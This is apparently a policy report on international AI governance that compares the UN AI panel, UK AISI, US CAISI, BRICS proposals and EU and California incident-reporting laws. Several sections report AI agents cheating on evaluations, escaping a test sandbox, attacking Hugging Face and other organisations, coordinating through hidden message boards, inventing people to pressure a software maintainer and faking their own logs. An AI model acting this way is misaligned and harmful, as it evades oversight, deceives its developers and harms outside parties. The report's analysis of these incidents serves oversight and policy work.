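People often compare these bodies to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has summarised climate research for governments since 1988. In 1995 its scientists wrote that the balance of evidence suggested a "discernible" human influence on the climate, and by 2021 they called human influence on warming "unequivocal". Governments had approved both statements, so although they could still argue about who should cut emissions, it became very hard for any of them to dispute the basic science in a negotiation.

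That authority comes from the approval procedure. Governments help to choose the questions, review the drafts and approve the summaries for policymakers, while scientists remain responsible for the evidence. But the procedure is too slow for AI, because an IPCC cycle takes six or seven years. According to the UN panel, the top score on FrontierMath, a hard test of mathematical reasoning, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026.

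| | IPCC | UN AI panel | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the last word on the text | Governments approve the summaries; scientists answer for the evidence | The 40 members | The chair and the writers |
| Usual pace | Six to seven years per cycle | One report a year, plus briefs | About one report a year |
| Can test a system or compel disclosure | No | No | No |

Both AI bodies gave up government approval of their findings to gain speed and independence, so a government that dislikes a finding can say it never agreed to it. The United States is well placed to do this. Even an annual report can be out of date when it is published. In July the UN panel wrote that agents would "soon" complete tasks that take programmers days or weeks if the trend continued, but in June METR had already described agents doing weeks of work.

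The comparison with climate science fails on access to data. The IPCC has never inspected a power station or ordered an oil company to open its files. It hasn't needed to, because anyone can measure the atmosphere, and thousands of scientists publish readings from satellites and weather stations. Nobody outside Anthropic could test Model 2, the internal model in the company's August risk report, without the company's agreement. A panel that summarises published research can establish that models often recognise when they are being tested, but it can't find out whether Model 2 does.

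### What Guterres asked for

Guterres took up the developers' warnings on 16 September, three days after Ramaphosa did, telling a press conference that the world could not afford to ignore concerns from "those on the frontlines" of AI development, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He called for coordinated global guardrails and a shared way to identify when more powerful systems need stronger safeguards. He dismissed isolated voluntary pauses that nobody can verify, a fair criticism of what most AI executives were offering that week. On 22 September he used his last address to the General Assembly to urge world leaders to regulate AI, according to Slodkowski's *UN chief calls for AI curbs and end to wars* (2026).

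At a summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November, he made a more definite request, urging governments to agree within a year on a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with "independent, credible oversight", according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he also asked for independent ways to evaluate powerful systems and more openness about serious incidents and near misses. Other participants wanted regional pools of AI chips for poorer countries.

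This is very close to Ramaphosa's package of evaluation, incident reports, safeguards and investment, so South Africa's proposal now has a larger competitor. Guterres didn't necessarily take anything from the speech, since the same ideas had circulated for years, including in the UN panel's July report.

Guterres told the Security Council on 24 November that governments should use the panel and the Dialogue to agree on common methods of evaluating and verifying risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). But under the founding resolution the panel can only describe such methods. Applying them would require a new mandate, new funding and access to models. The United States could not block a mandate in the General Assembly, where it has no veto, but it could tell American companies not to cooperate. Guterres leaves office at the end of December,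 and his successor may not share his priorities or his deadline.

### Would a BRICS mechanism duplicate the UN panel?

Critics of Ramaphosa's proposal can point to the BRICS leaders' promise at Rio to avoid duplication. The UN panel already provides independent science on AI to every government, free of charge, and a quarter of its members come from BRICS countries. A second group of experts would have to draw on the same small pool of scientists, and it would speak for eleven governments, while the UN panel can address 193. It could also give BRICS governments an excuse to ignore UN findings they disliked.

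This is a strong argument against a BRICS panel that summarises research, but it fails against a BRICS body that tests models, because neither the UN panel nor the International AI Safety Report does any testing. The UN panel identified the lack of independent assessment as a central problem, but its mandate doesn't allow its members to fix it.

A testing body could make the UN panel more useful. The panel is limited to existing research, much of which now comes from developers or from a few institutes in rich countries. If BRICS scientists published results on, say, how a DeepSeek model handles requests in Portuguese and Amharic for help with hacking, the panel could include those results in its next annual report. This would only work if BRICS published the methods and data as well as the verdicts. The panel could not use results that the mechanism reported privately to the eleven BRICS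 governments.

Governments have also tolerated overlap before. The International AI Safety Report had already published a full edition when the General Assembly created the UN panel. India's Ravindran advised on the 2025 edition and now sits on the panel. The panel defends the overlap in its FAQ by saying that it is a permanent body with members from every region. That is true, but much of its first report covers material that was already familiar.

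If the BRICS mechanism did test models, its more serious competitors would be the government institutes that already do so.

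## Government institutes that test AI models

Britain already has roughly what Ramaphosa asked BRICS to create. Its AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023, has tested more than 30 frontier models, some of them before release. The United States has a counterpart, and both belong to a ten-member international network that compares testing methods and includes no BRICS countries.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

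AISI is a research organisation inside the British government's technology department. It lists funding of £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion of public computing. METR, by comparison, has about 35 employees. In October 2026 the government promised AISI another £120 million, nearly twice its annual budget (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026).

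The institute's work covers five of the seven dangers Ramaphosa named: hacking, biological weapons, autonomous action, manipulation and loss of control. It has also run a small study of how AI affects productivity at work. Its listed research areas do not include mass surveillance.

Developers give AISI their models under voluntary agreements, as Shepparton News noted. According to Rowe in *MPs on AI*, a committee of MPs found in 2024 that the institute could not access some developers' models before release, despite a promise made at the Bletchley summit, and asked the next government to name any company that had refused. Since then AISI has announced partnerships with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Some developers let it switch off the filters that block dangerous requests.

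Early access can make a model safer. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, AISI found more than a dozen weaknesses that people could have used to get help with biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed them all, according to CEPA, a think tank. An evaluator that had to wait for the public version would have found the same weaknesses only after millions of people had the model.

Companies probably trust AISI partly because of who works there. Its chief technology officer came from OpenAI, and its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. These ties also give outsiders reason to wonder how strict AISI will be with its staff's former colleagues. A BRICS evaluator would have fewer such ties, and therefore fewer people who know how frontier companies work.

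The institute is not independent of the British government. Its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI, and the government has other dealings with the companies AISI tests. In the October package, for example, OpenAI and Anthropic offered up to £200 million in model credits to a separate state laboratory for biosecurity. Parliament has also sometimes found it hard to question AISI. In September, the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained that it had waited almost two months for confirmation of a meeting.

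AISI, the British institute, advises the government and cannot stop a release. When an MP asked in April 2026 about requiring independent safety assessments for AI with dangerous offensive capabilities, the minister replied that AISI's role was to build evidence and inform the government (Narayan, 2026, in *Artificial Intelligence*). AISI therefore has about the same formal powers as the mechanism Ramaphosa proposed. AISI's influence comes from its access, its skill and the government's willingness to listen to it.

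### What AISI found in 2026

Most important for BRICS, AISI reported in July that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. When testers find a dangerous skill in a closed American model, governments may have about half a year to prepare before anyone can download an open-weight model with the same skill.

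AISI also found that models cheated in every one of its hacking evaluations, which can make them look more capable than they are. Small computing budgets have the opposite effect, because agents can solve harder tasks with more computing time. "The most informative evaluations may be expensive," the institute warned in a briefing quoted in MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). A poorly funded BRICS evaluator would probably report that models are safer than they are.

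In April, an agent in one of AISI's closed test environments identified the organisation running it and one of the operators. In September, the institute found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. A supply-chain attack plants harmful code in software that other people later install.

On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic leaving a routine hacking test. The testers had given seven models a challenge in a mock network, with access to the open internet and the developers' filters turned off. In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent targeted real people or organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused,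 and AISI has found no evidence of harm outside the test.

Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs, about one in five. But the runs were not independent, because agents had left messages and accounts that later agents picked up, so the usual formulas for estimating a rate do not apply. Mistakes in some of the instructions had also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge by legitimate means. AISI says that it cannot yet estimate how often agents would misbehave elsewhere.

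The incident is still a serious warning to anyone planning a new testing body. Even at one of the world's best-funded government testing institutes, nobody noticed the behaviour until three days after it began on 25 July. AISI has since tightened its controls on internet access and begun monitoring tests as they run. It also wants METR to conduct an independent review, although METR is not fully independent of AISI because it receives some of its funding from it. The eleven BRICS governments would need to agree in advance who would be responsible if an agent run by a BRICS evaluator attacked a company in a member state.

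The incident also shows how quickly an evaluator's conclusions can become outdated. In December 2025 the UK government announced that no model in AISI's tests had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour. By November 2026 AISI was telling Prime Minister Andy Burnham that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

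### The US centre and its tests of Chinese models

The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and, with its British partner, tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. It has since become known for its evaluations of Chinese open-weight models. *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, an August 2026 Just Security article by a former State Department official, counts five reports on these models since January 2025.

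In one of these, published in 2025, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. The security findings were serious, since one DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them. But adoption measures market success, and counting DeepSeek's lower adoption as a shortcoming made the evaluation look partly like trade promotion. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, added to that impression when he presented it, according to MeriTalk, as a study of "American vs. adversary AI".

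CAISI's May evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI, 2026) is a better test of whether national interest affects the results. By DeepSeek's own figures, the model matched American models about two months older. CAISI rated it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months older. AISI's estimate of four to seven months falls in between, but it covers only hacking, whereas CAISI tested five fields.

CAISI used a method for comparing students in exams to combine its test results. The method estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together. The chance that a model solves a task is σ(*θ* − *δ*), where *θ* is the model's ability, *δ* is the task's difficulty and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The chance is one half when ability equals difficulty. On CAISI's published scale, every 200 points triple the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 scored 800, Anthropic's Claude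 Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek solves half the time, Opus would succeed about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

A single score of this kind depends on which tests go into it. Six of CAISI's nine show where the gap comes from:

| Test | Who has the questions | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Public | 90% | 91% | 96% |
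| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | Public | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | Public | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | A few outside organisations | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| PortBench (translating programs) | CAISI | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | CAISI, using a university's exercises | 32% | 46% | 71% |

DeepSeek V4 roughly matches Opus 4.6 on the public tests but falls well behind on the other three. The most likely explanation is that public tests overstate a model's ability, because the questions or similar ones can end up in its training data and developers report the tests on which their models do well. A sceptic in Beijing could object that CAISI built two of the three tests on which DeepSeek did worst, and that nobody in China can rerun PortBench. Outsiders can't check an evaluator's work when it keeps its questions secret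 to stop models from learning the answers.

As precautions, CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond to check that it was running the model properly. It also reported that DeepSeek V4 was cheaper to run than a comparable American model on five of seven tests, a finding that helps a Chinese competitor. In its 2025 evaluation, CAISI had listed cost among DeepSeek's weaknesses. An evaluator producing propaganda would have had little apparent reason to report the change.

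Politics seems to have affected the choice of models and the timing of publication more than the measurements. The former official recalls that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but that the results went unpublished for months because the Commerce Department's leaders could not decide what to do with them. The article calls for more testing partly to justify restrictions on Chinese models, and predicts that Beijing will dismiss those restrictions as American protectionism. A Chinese developer that reads the article will struggle to see CAISI as a neutral laboratory.

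The article also makes broader claims than some of CAISI's work. It describes Chinese models as increasingly aligned with the Communist Party in every language tested, but CAISI found that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking was highly censored in Chinese and relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic.

In July 2026 the British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, jointly tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model that Moonshot released on 16 July. They published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) a week after the release, before Moonshot's planned deadline for making the weights available. It was AISI's first separate assessment of a Chinese model.

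Kimi K3 was well behind the best American models. In a simulated attack on a company network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the American models. In 41 tasks based on flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, it never gained full control of the target, while the American models did in about 20. But its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, and it completed the network attack in one of ten attempts.

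One success in ten attempts leaves a lot of uncertainty, because a model that succeeds 30% of the time would get one or none about 15% of the time. The simulated network also had no defenders. Even so, the two institutes showed that evaluators can produce a useful warning within days, from limited tests, about a model whose developer is on the other side of a political divide, though neither institute could have delayed the open release.

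### An international network without BRICS

The institutes formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), with Britain as coordinator, as the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* explains. The new name leaves out safety and emphasizes measurement, which governments can agree on more easily when their views of AI's dangers differ.

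The joint exercises of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes have focused more on how to test models than on judging them. In the first, in late 2024, American, British and Singaporean teams ran Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 on the same three public tests. The network recorded choices such as how much randomness to allow in the answers and how long they could be. Even such seemingly minor choices can change a score, so two honest laboratories may get different results for the same model. If a BRICS evaluator ignored this work, other countries would have trouble comparing its results with theirs.

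In the second exercise, members tested whether models follow safety rules equally well in different languages, including Swahili, Farsi and Telugu. Singapore, Japan and Britain led it, and Kenya took part, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. Safeguards were stronger in some languages than in others. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from the same department, describes the third exercise, which dealt with AI agents that might leak sensitive information, commit fraud or attack computers. NAAIMES again lists Kenya among the participants. The published lists for these two exercises do not name the United States, although it remains a member.

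In July 2026 the members met in Seoul and completed their first guide for outside evaluators, NAAIMES (2026). It covers choosing tests, getting a model's best performance and keeping records that let others compare results. The members plan to work on agents next, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). That article also summarises the French institute's advice on working with little money, which is to decide first which government decision a test should inform, then run a cheap version and go further only if it finds something. This approach would suit BRICS well, since a small evaluator could not cover all seven dangers.

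NAAIMES does not run a permanent joint testing programme, and the former State Department official would like it to start one. Such a programme would overlap much more with Ramaphosa's idea than the network does now.

Kenya is the network's only African member, and it is neither a member nor a partner country of BRICS. It has no frontier developer, which suggests that a country can take part in testing without building the most advanced models. South Africa could ask to join on the same basis, and would probably get trained staff and common methods sooner than from a new BRICS body. But the network would not give South Africa a mechanism in which developing countries set the agenda, which Ramaphosa also wanted.

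### What BRICS members have of their own

India announced an AI Safety Institute in January 2025. It connects universities and research groups, and has no single large laboratory like Britain's. The Indian research projects most closely linked to it cover subjects such as deepfakes, bias and privacy, which are closer to the harms that BRICS leaders named in 2025 than to Ramaphosa's list. The former State Department official wants India to join the United States and its partners in assessing Chinese models. If India agreed, it would be testing Chinese models with those countries while sharing control of a BRICS evaluator with China.

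China's counterpart is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which began work in February 2025, around the time of the Paris AI summit. It too connects existing bodies, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and represents them abroad. Its member institutions do the testing. In July 2025 the Shanghai laboratory published a study of frontier models that covered hacking, biological risks, persuasion, deception and self-copying, and the laboratory concluded that none of them had crossed its "red lines". China therefore has people who can test models, but the laboratory is state-backed and trains its own models, so it could not count as independent when judging Chinese AI.

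Brazil, the United Arab Emirates and South Africa appear to have no state institute that regularly publishes tests of frontier models. The Emirates also have a conflict of interest, because a government-funded institute in Abu Dhabi builds the Falcon models. Brazil may prefer to work through the UN. At the General Assembly in September, President Lula accused large technology companies of bypassing the UN and its scientific panel, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

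A BRICS evaluator would therefore depend heavily on India and China at first. The former State Department official estimates that a robust CAISI, including regular tests of Chinese models, would cost $60 million a year. If eleven governments split the same budget equally, each would pay about $5.5 million a year. Experienced testers and access to closed models would be much harder to get than the money.

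### Would a BRICS evaluator be fairer?

French President Emmanuel Macron expressed some support for the idea of separate evaluators on 22 September, nine days after Ramaphosa spoke. He told the General Assembly that every region should have its own computing power and models, and should be able to examine any AI it relies on. He wanted countries to "build the capacity to audit these models" rather than leave auditing to a few private companies, Global Times reported. Three days later he called for an "international organisation" on AI, according to Noovo Info's *IA* (2026).

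Macron's argument is about dependence. A country that relies on American companies to tell it whether their models are safe has little protection if the companies are wrong, and relying on the American or British government only makes it dependent on that government instead. CAISI's record partly supports this concern. It publishes on Chinese models while the American government wants to restrict them, and the British institute published only on American models until 2026. Neither institute was set up to serve a government in Africa or Latin America that wants to compare DeepSeek with Claude for use in its hospitals.

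However, BRICS is an odd answer to Macron's call because it is not a region. Its members are spread over four continents and share few languages, laws or markets. An African evaluator could focus on the continent's own languages and public services, and South Africa could start one without China's or Russia's consent.

The larger problem is that doubts about national bias also apply to BRICS. If China could delay a critical report on a DeepSeek model while reports on American models were published on time, US officials would have as much reason to distrust the BRICS evaluator as Chinese officials have to distrust CAISI. They might have more, since China would be both a sponsor and a competitor.

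Rivalry inside BRICS could make its evaluations more credible. India and China have little reason to do each other favours in AI, so a result their teams reached separately would be more convincing than one from either alone. But this would require rules that stopped governments from interfering with the results. The evaluators could commit to their tests in advance, as CAISI did, and publish automatically after a fixed number of days. Developers could reply, but no government could hold a report back. It is doubtful that all eleven members would accept such rules. Without them, a BRICS evaluator would offer little that the existing national institutes do not.

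Britain has since offered governments another route. On 30 November Burnham said he was opening AISI's "capabilities and expertise" to other countries, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He wants the G20, a group of major economies that Britain will chair in 2027, to agree that independent experts can check how developers manage risks. South Africa, Brazil, India and China are all members. Using British help would be quicker for South Africa than building an institute, but it would still depend on what Britain chose to test and on access that companies can withdraw.

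BRICS could cheaply test whether it needs its own evaluator before building one. DeepSeek V4's weights are public, and American and British evaluators have both published estimates of how far it lags behind the leading models. Indian, Brazilian and South African researchers could rerun the public tests and write new, secret ones. If they also found a gap of about eight months, China would find it harder to blame American bias. CAISI would have to explain the discrepancy if they found a much smaller gap.

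## Laws and pledges on incident reports, audits and safeguards

BRICS researchers could test DeepSeek's public weights themselves, but they would depend on OpenAI's own reports to learn about an accident inside its laboratory. Ramaphosa wanted reports of serious incidents to be mandatory and safeguards to become stronger as AI systems become more capable. The European Union and California already have laws on both subjects, and a break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 was an early test of those laws.

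### Reporting in the EU and California

| | EU AI Act and code of practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Developers of frontier models |
| What | Serious incidents | "Critical safety incidents", most of which involve death or injury |
| To whom | The European Commission's AI Office | The Governor's Office of Emergency Services |
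| How fast | Without undue delay; signatories of the code promise a first report within 2 to 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |

The EU presumes that a model has systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it, a threshold that frontier models exceed. The AI Act sets no deadline in days for reporting serious incidents involving these models. The deadlines are in a code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act. A signatory has two days to report if its model may have caused a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. It has five days for a serious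 cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious damage to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

The first report may have gaps, as long as the company records them. The full report must also cover any safeguard failures and any pattern linked to the incident, including near misses. The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and restrict a model's sale in the EU. Ramaphosa's proposal includes none of these powers.

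A separate EU regime will apply to high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. According to the law firm Freshfields, their providers will have to report incidents to national authorities within 15 days, or two in urgent cases. The EU postponed these duties this summer, so they will start in December 2027 at the earliest.

California's law has applied since 1 January 2026. It defines a critical safety incident as one of four things:

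- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and a person dies or is injured;
- a catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

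"Catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. A model that injured nobody but secretly copied itself to another company's servers might therefore go unreported, unless it fitted the last category.

The reports can also be very short. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), they must give the nature of the incident, its date and whether it was associated with the use of a frontier model. The law exempts the reports from public records requests (*What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*). The state must produce an anonymised summary once a year (Center for AI Safety, *AI Safety Newsletter #63*).

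The penalties differ even more than the rules. Under the formula given by the law firm Latham & Watkins, a company with a turnover of €20 billion could face an EU fine of up to €600 million. Another law firm, O'Melveny, puts California's maximum at $1 million per violation, equal to about half an hour of the same company's turnover.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) defends California's approach. AI changes so quickly that detailed rules may soon be wrong, so SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions and gives officials some means to check them. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. The checking is the weaker part of SB 53, which does not require outside audits. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required them annually for the largest developers, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. At a hearing in August, the chair of the responsible Assembly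 committee said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The EU code does ask signatories to bring in independent evaluators, though with exceptions.

### What BRICS members require

In July 2025, China and the EU were the only jurisdictions that required incident reporting for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). China's reporting duties differ from those Ramaphosa described. Its 2023 rules require companies that offer generative AI to the public to report illegal content their systems produce. Under separate rules from November 2025, network operators must report major cybersecurity incidents within hours. These rules would cover banned political content or a hacked data centre, but neither deals specifically with an agent that deceives its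 developer.

India has no reporting law for frontier AI either, but its general cybersecurity rules cover some AI incidents. Since 2022, organisations in India that suffer a cyber incident, including an attack on an AI system, have had to report it to the national computer emergency team within six hours. If Hugging Face had been an Indian company, it would have had to report the July attack, though it could not have identified OpenAI as the attacker. Linking the attack to a model takes a second report from the developer, which Indian law doesn't require.

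Brazil's Senate passed an AI bill in December 2024 that would require companies to report serious incidents. No comparable duty appears to be in force in Brazil or the other eight members. Most BRICS governments would therefore have to write a law before the group could connect national reporting systems, as the EU does with food or drug safety alerts.

### Safeguards tied to capability thresholds

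Ramaphosa's other idea started with AI developers, several of which have published frameworks in which they promise stronger safeguards once a model can do certain dangerous things. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself.

A model reaches the "High" level if it could make existing routes to severe harm more effective, and "Critical" if it could open new ones. A model is High in hacking, for example, if it can carry out whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets by itself. OpenAI may release a High model only with safeguards it considers sufficient, and a Critical model must also have sufficient safeguards during development.

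Many dangerous tests happen before release. Testers who measure a model's hacking ability usually turn off its filters, so the model is least restrained when nobody yet knows what it can do. A BRICS rule that required safeguards only at release would not have prevented an escape in July. The rule would also have to cover the testing laboratory, with measures like the live monitoring and tighter internet controls that AISI introduced after its own incident that month.

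A second problem with voluntary thresholds is that companies can change them. OpenAI's 2025 framework allowed it to relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cites a finding by the Future of Life Institute, a safety nonprofit, that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause development near certain red lines.

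SB 53 gives these promises some legal force, since a large developer must publish a framework and follow it. But the state doesn't prescribe what the framework should contain. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in September a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of releasing its Astra models without the risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control. If the group is right, OpenAI may have broken the law by failing to keep its promise, although a competitor that had never promised such an assessment could have released the same model legally.

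If BRICS governments want safeguards to rise with capability, they probably have to set the threshold themselves, or at least set a minimum that every company's framework must meet, because otherwise the cautious companies take on the most legal risk.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its AI agents could hack when they escaped an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. They attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July, according to the OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. On 21 July, OpenAI said its agents were responsible.

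METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) followed on 26 August. About 1,200 agents had found an unauthorised message board, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reported that two METR researchers and a contractor from Redwood Research carried out the investigation at OpenAI in six days.

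California law probably did not require anyone to report the attack. An official of the state's Office of Emergency Services told legislators on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold". No one had died or been hurt, so only the category on deception could apply.

Arnold and Llerena (2026) analyzed that category in July in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. They thought it arguable that the agents had deceived OpenAI. They also thought the exception for tests might not apply, because OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, not deception. KQED read the exception more broadly, as covering the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena thought the hardest condition to meet was that the incident had to show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Damage to one company's servers is far less severe than 50 deaths.

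The case for a report grew stronger when METR found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which is much closer to deception than anything public in July. But California's official had given his view sixteen days before METR published. Arnold and Llerena had warned of this problem, in which a company may need an investigation to find out whether an incident meets the definition, even though the report is meant to start that investigation.

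Lawyers disagree about whether the EU's AI Act required the attack to be reported. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that it likely fell outside the reporting rules because the Act exempts testing before a model goes on the market. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that it was reportable but that future incidents may not be. One of the two models that OpenAI named, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale in Europe, as the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, a business association, pointed out. This counts strongly in favour of a duty to report. If every agent had been running on an unreleased model, Küsters's argument would be much harder to answer. Developers usually have stronger models than the ones they have released, so the next escape could easily involve only unreleased models.

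OpenAI reported the attack to the EU's AI Office. It also told Bloomberg that it had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities, and the OECD entry mentions the FBI. In an earlier incident, in May, its agents targeted RubyGems, a public store of software packages. Outside researchers revealed this in September, and Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* says a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had not filed a report. OpenAI said that its agents had used the site for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm an attempt to exploit security flaws.

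Accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported another incident, in which agents took over a dormant German website and used it to exchange messages. Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported it. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* quotes a Commission spokesman confirming a report, though he would not say when it had arrived. The date matters most because the rule requires reporting "without undue delay".

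The AI Office wanted more than the companies had offered. By mid-October it had sent formal requests for information to OpenAI and to Anthropic, whose model had gained access to three outside organisations. The requests covered security, monitoring and external evaluation, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews story. This was the first real use of the Office's new powers. It came three months after the attack, and the Office was still collecting basic documents.

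### What a BRICS mechanism could have learned

In July, a BRICS evaluator would have had access only to public information. It could have read the statements by Hugging Face and OpenAI and, at the end of August, METR's report. It would have had no right to see OpenAI's report to Brussels, and California had no report to share.

Relying on METR's report would also have left serious gaps. OpenAI limited the investigators to 18 days of records, from 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. Mission Local reported that the investigators agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded. They could therefore describe what the agents did but could not assess whether OpenAI should have stopped them sooner.

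Answers to those questions would help a government decide what to require of other companies. Arnold and Llerena list several more: how hard the test environment was to escape, what instructions the agents had, how long OpenAI took to notice, and whether similar things had happened before. An evaluator with the answers could have copied the setup and tested DeepSeek or Falcon agents in it. Without them, it could not tell whether the July attack happened because the model was unusually capable or because the laboratory was unusually careless.

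The incidents in May would have been the most useful to know about. If a BRICS rule had covered near misses and OpenAI had reported the German website that month, evaluators could have warned other developers two months before the attack that agents were getting out of tests and leaving each other messages. The warning might not have prevented the attack, because OpenAI had its own warning signs and carried on. But if the rule had covered only serious damage, evaluators would have had nothing to pass on.

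BRICS could add the most by covering Chinese developers. When KQED wrote about the break-in in July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had publicly disclosed such escapes. Meta did so later. It's unlikely that only American agents misbehave. Chinese companies have the same reasons as any others not to disclose incidents, and so far no foreign evaluator can compel them to. A BRICS reporting agreement that China obeyed would produce information that neither the EU nor California has.

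Court cases may reveal some of the information that the reporting laws did not. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI, as Duball reported in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, and sued the company in mid-November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws, which are far older than SB 53. It alleges that in the weeks before the attack OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. It also notes OpenAI's claim that it learned only from Hugging Face that it had lost control. OpenAI will have the chance to contest the allegations. If the case goes to trial, documents that no evaluator has seen could become public.

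OpenAI has asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

### Trump's refusal and the White House accord

An international body could get such information much more easily with Washington's help. President Donald Trump ruled out that help for any global regulator in his speech to the UN General Assembly on 22 September, nine days after Ramaphosa spoke. He dismissed international control of AI as a "globalist scheme" that his country would not accept. *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (Borenstein, 2026) reports that he compared warnings about AI to warnings about climate change, which he also dismisses. According to Global Times, he said of AI, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in."

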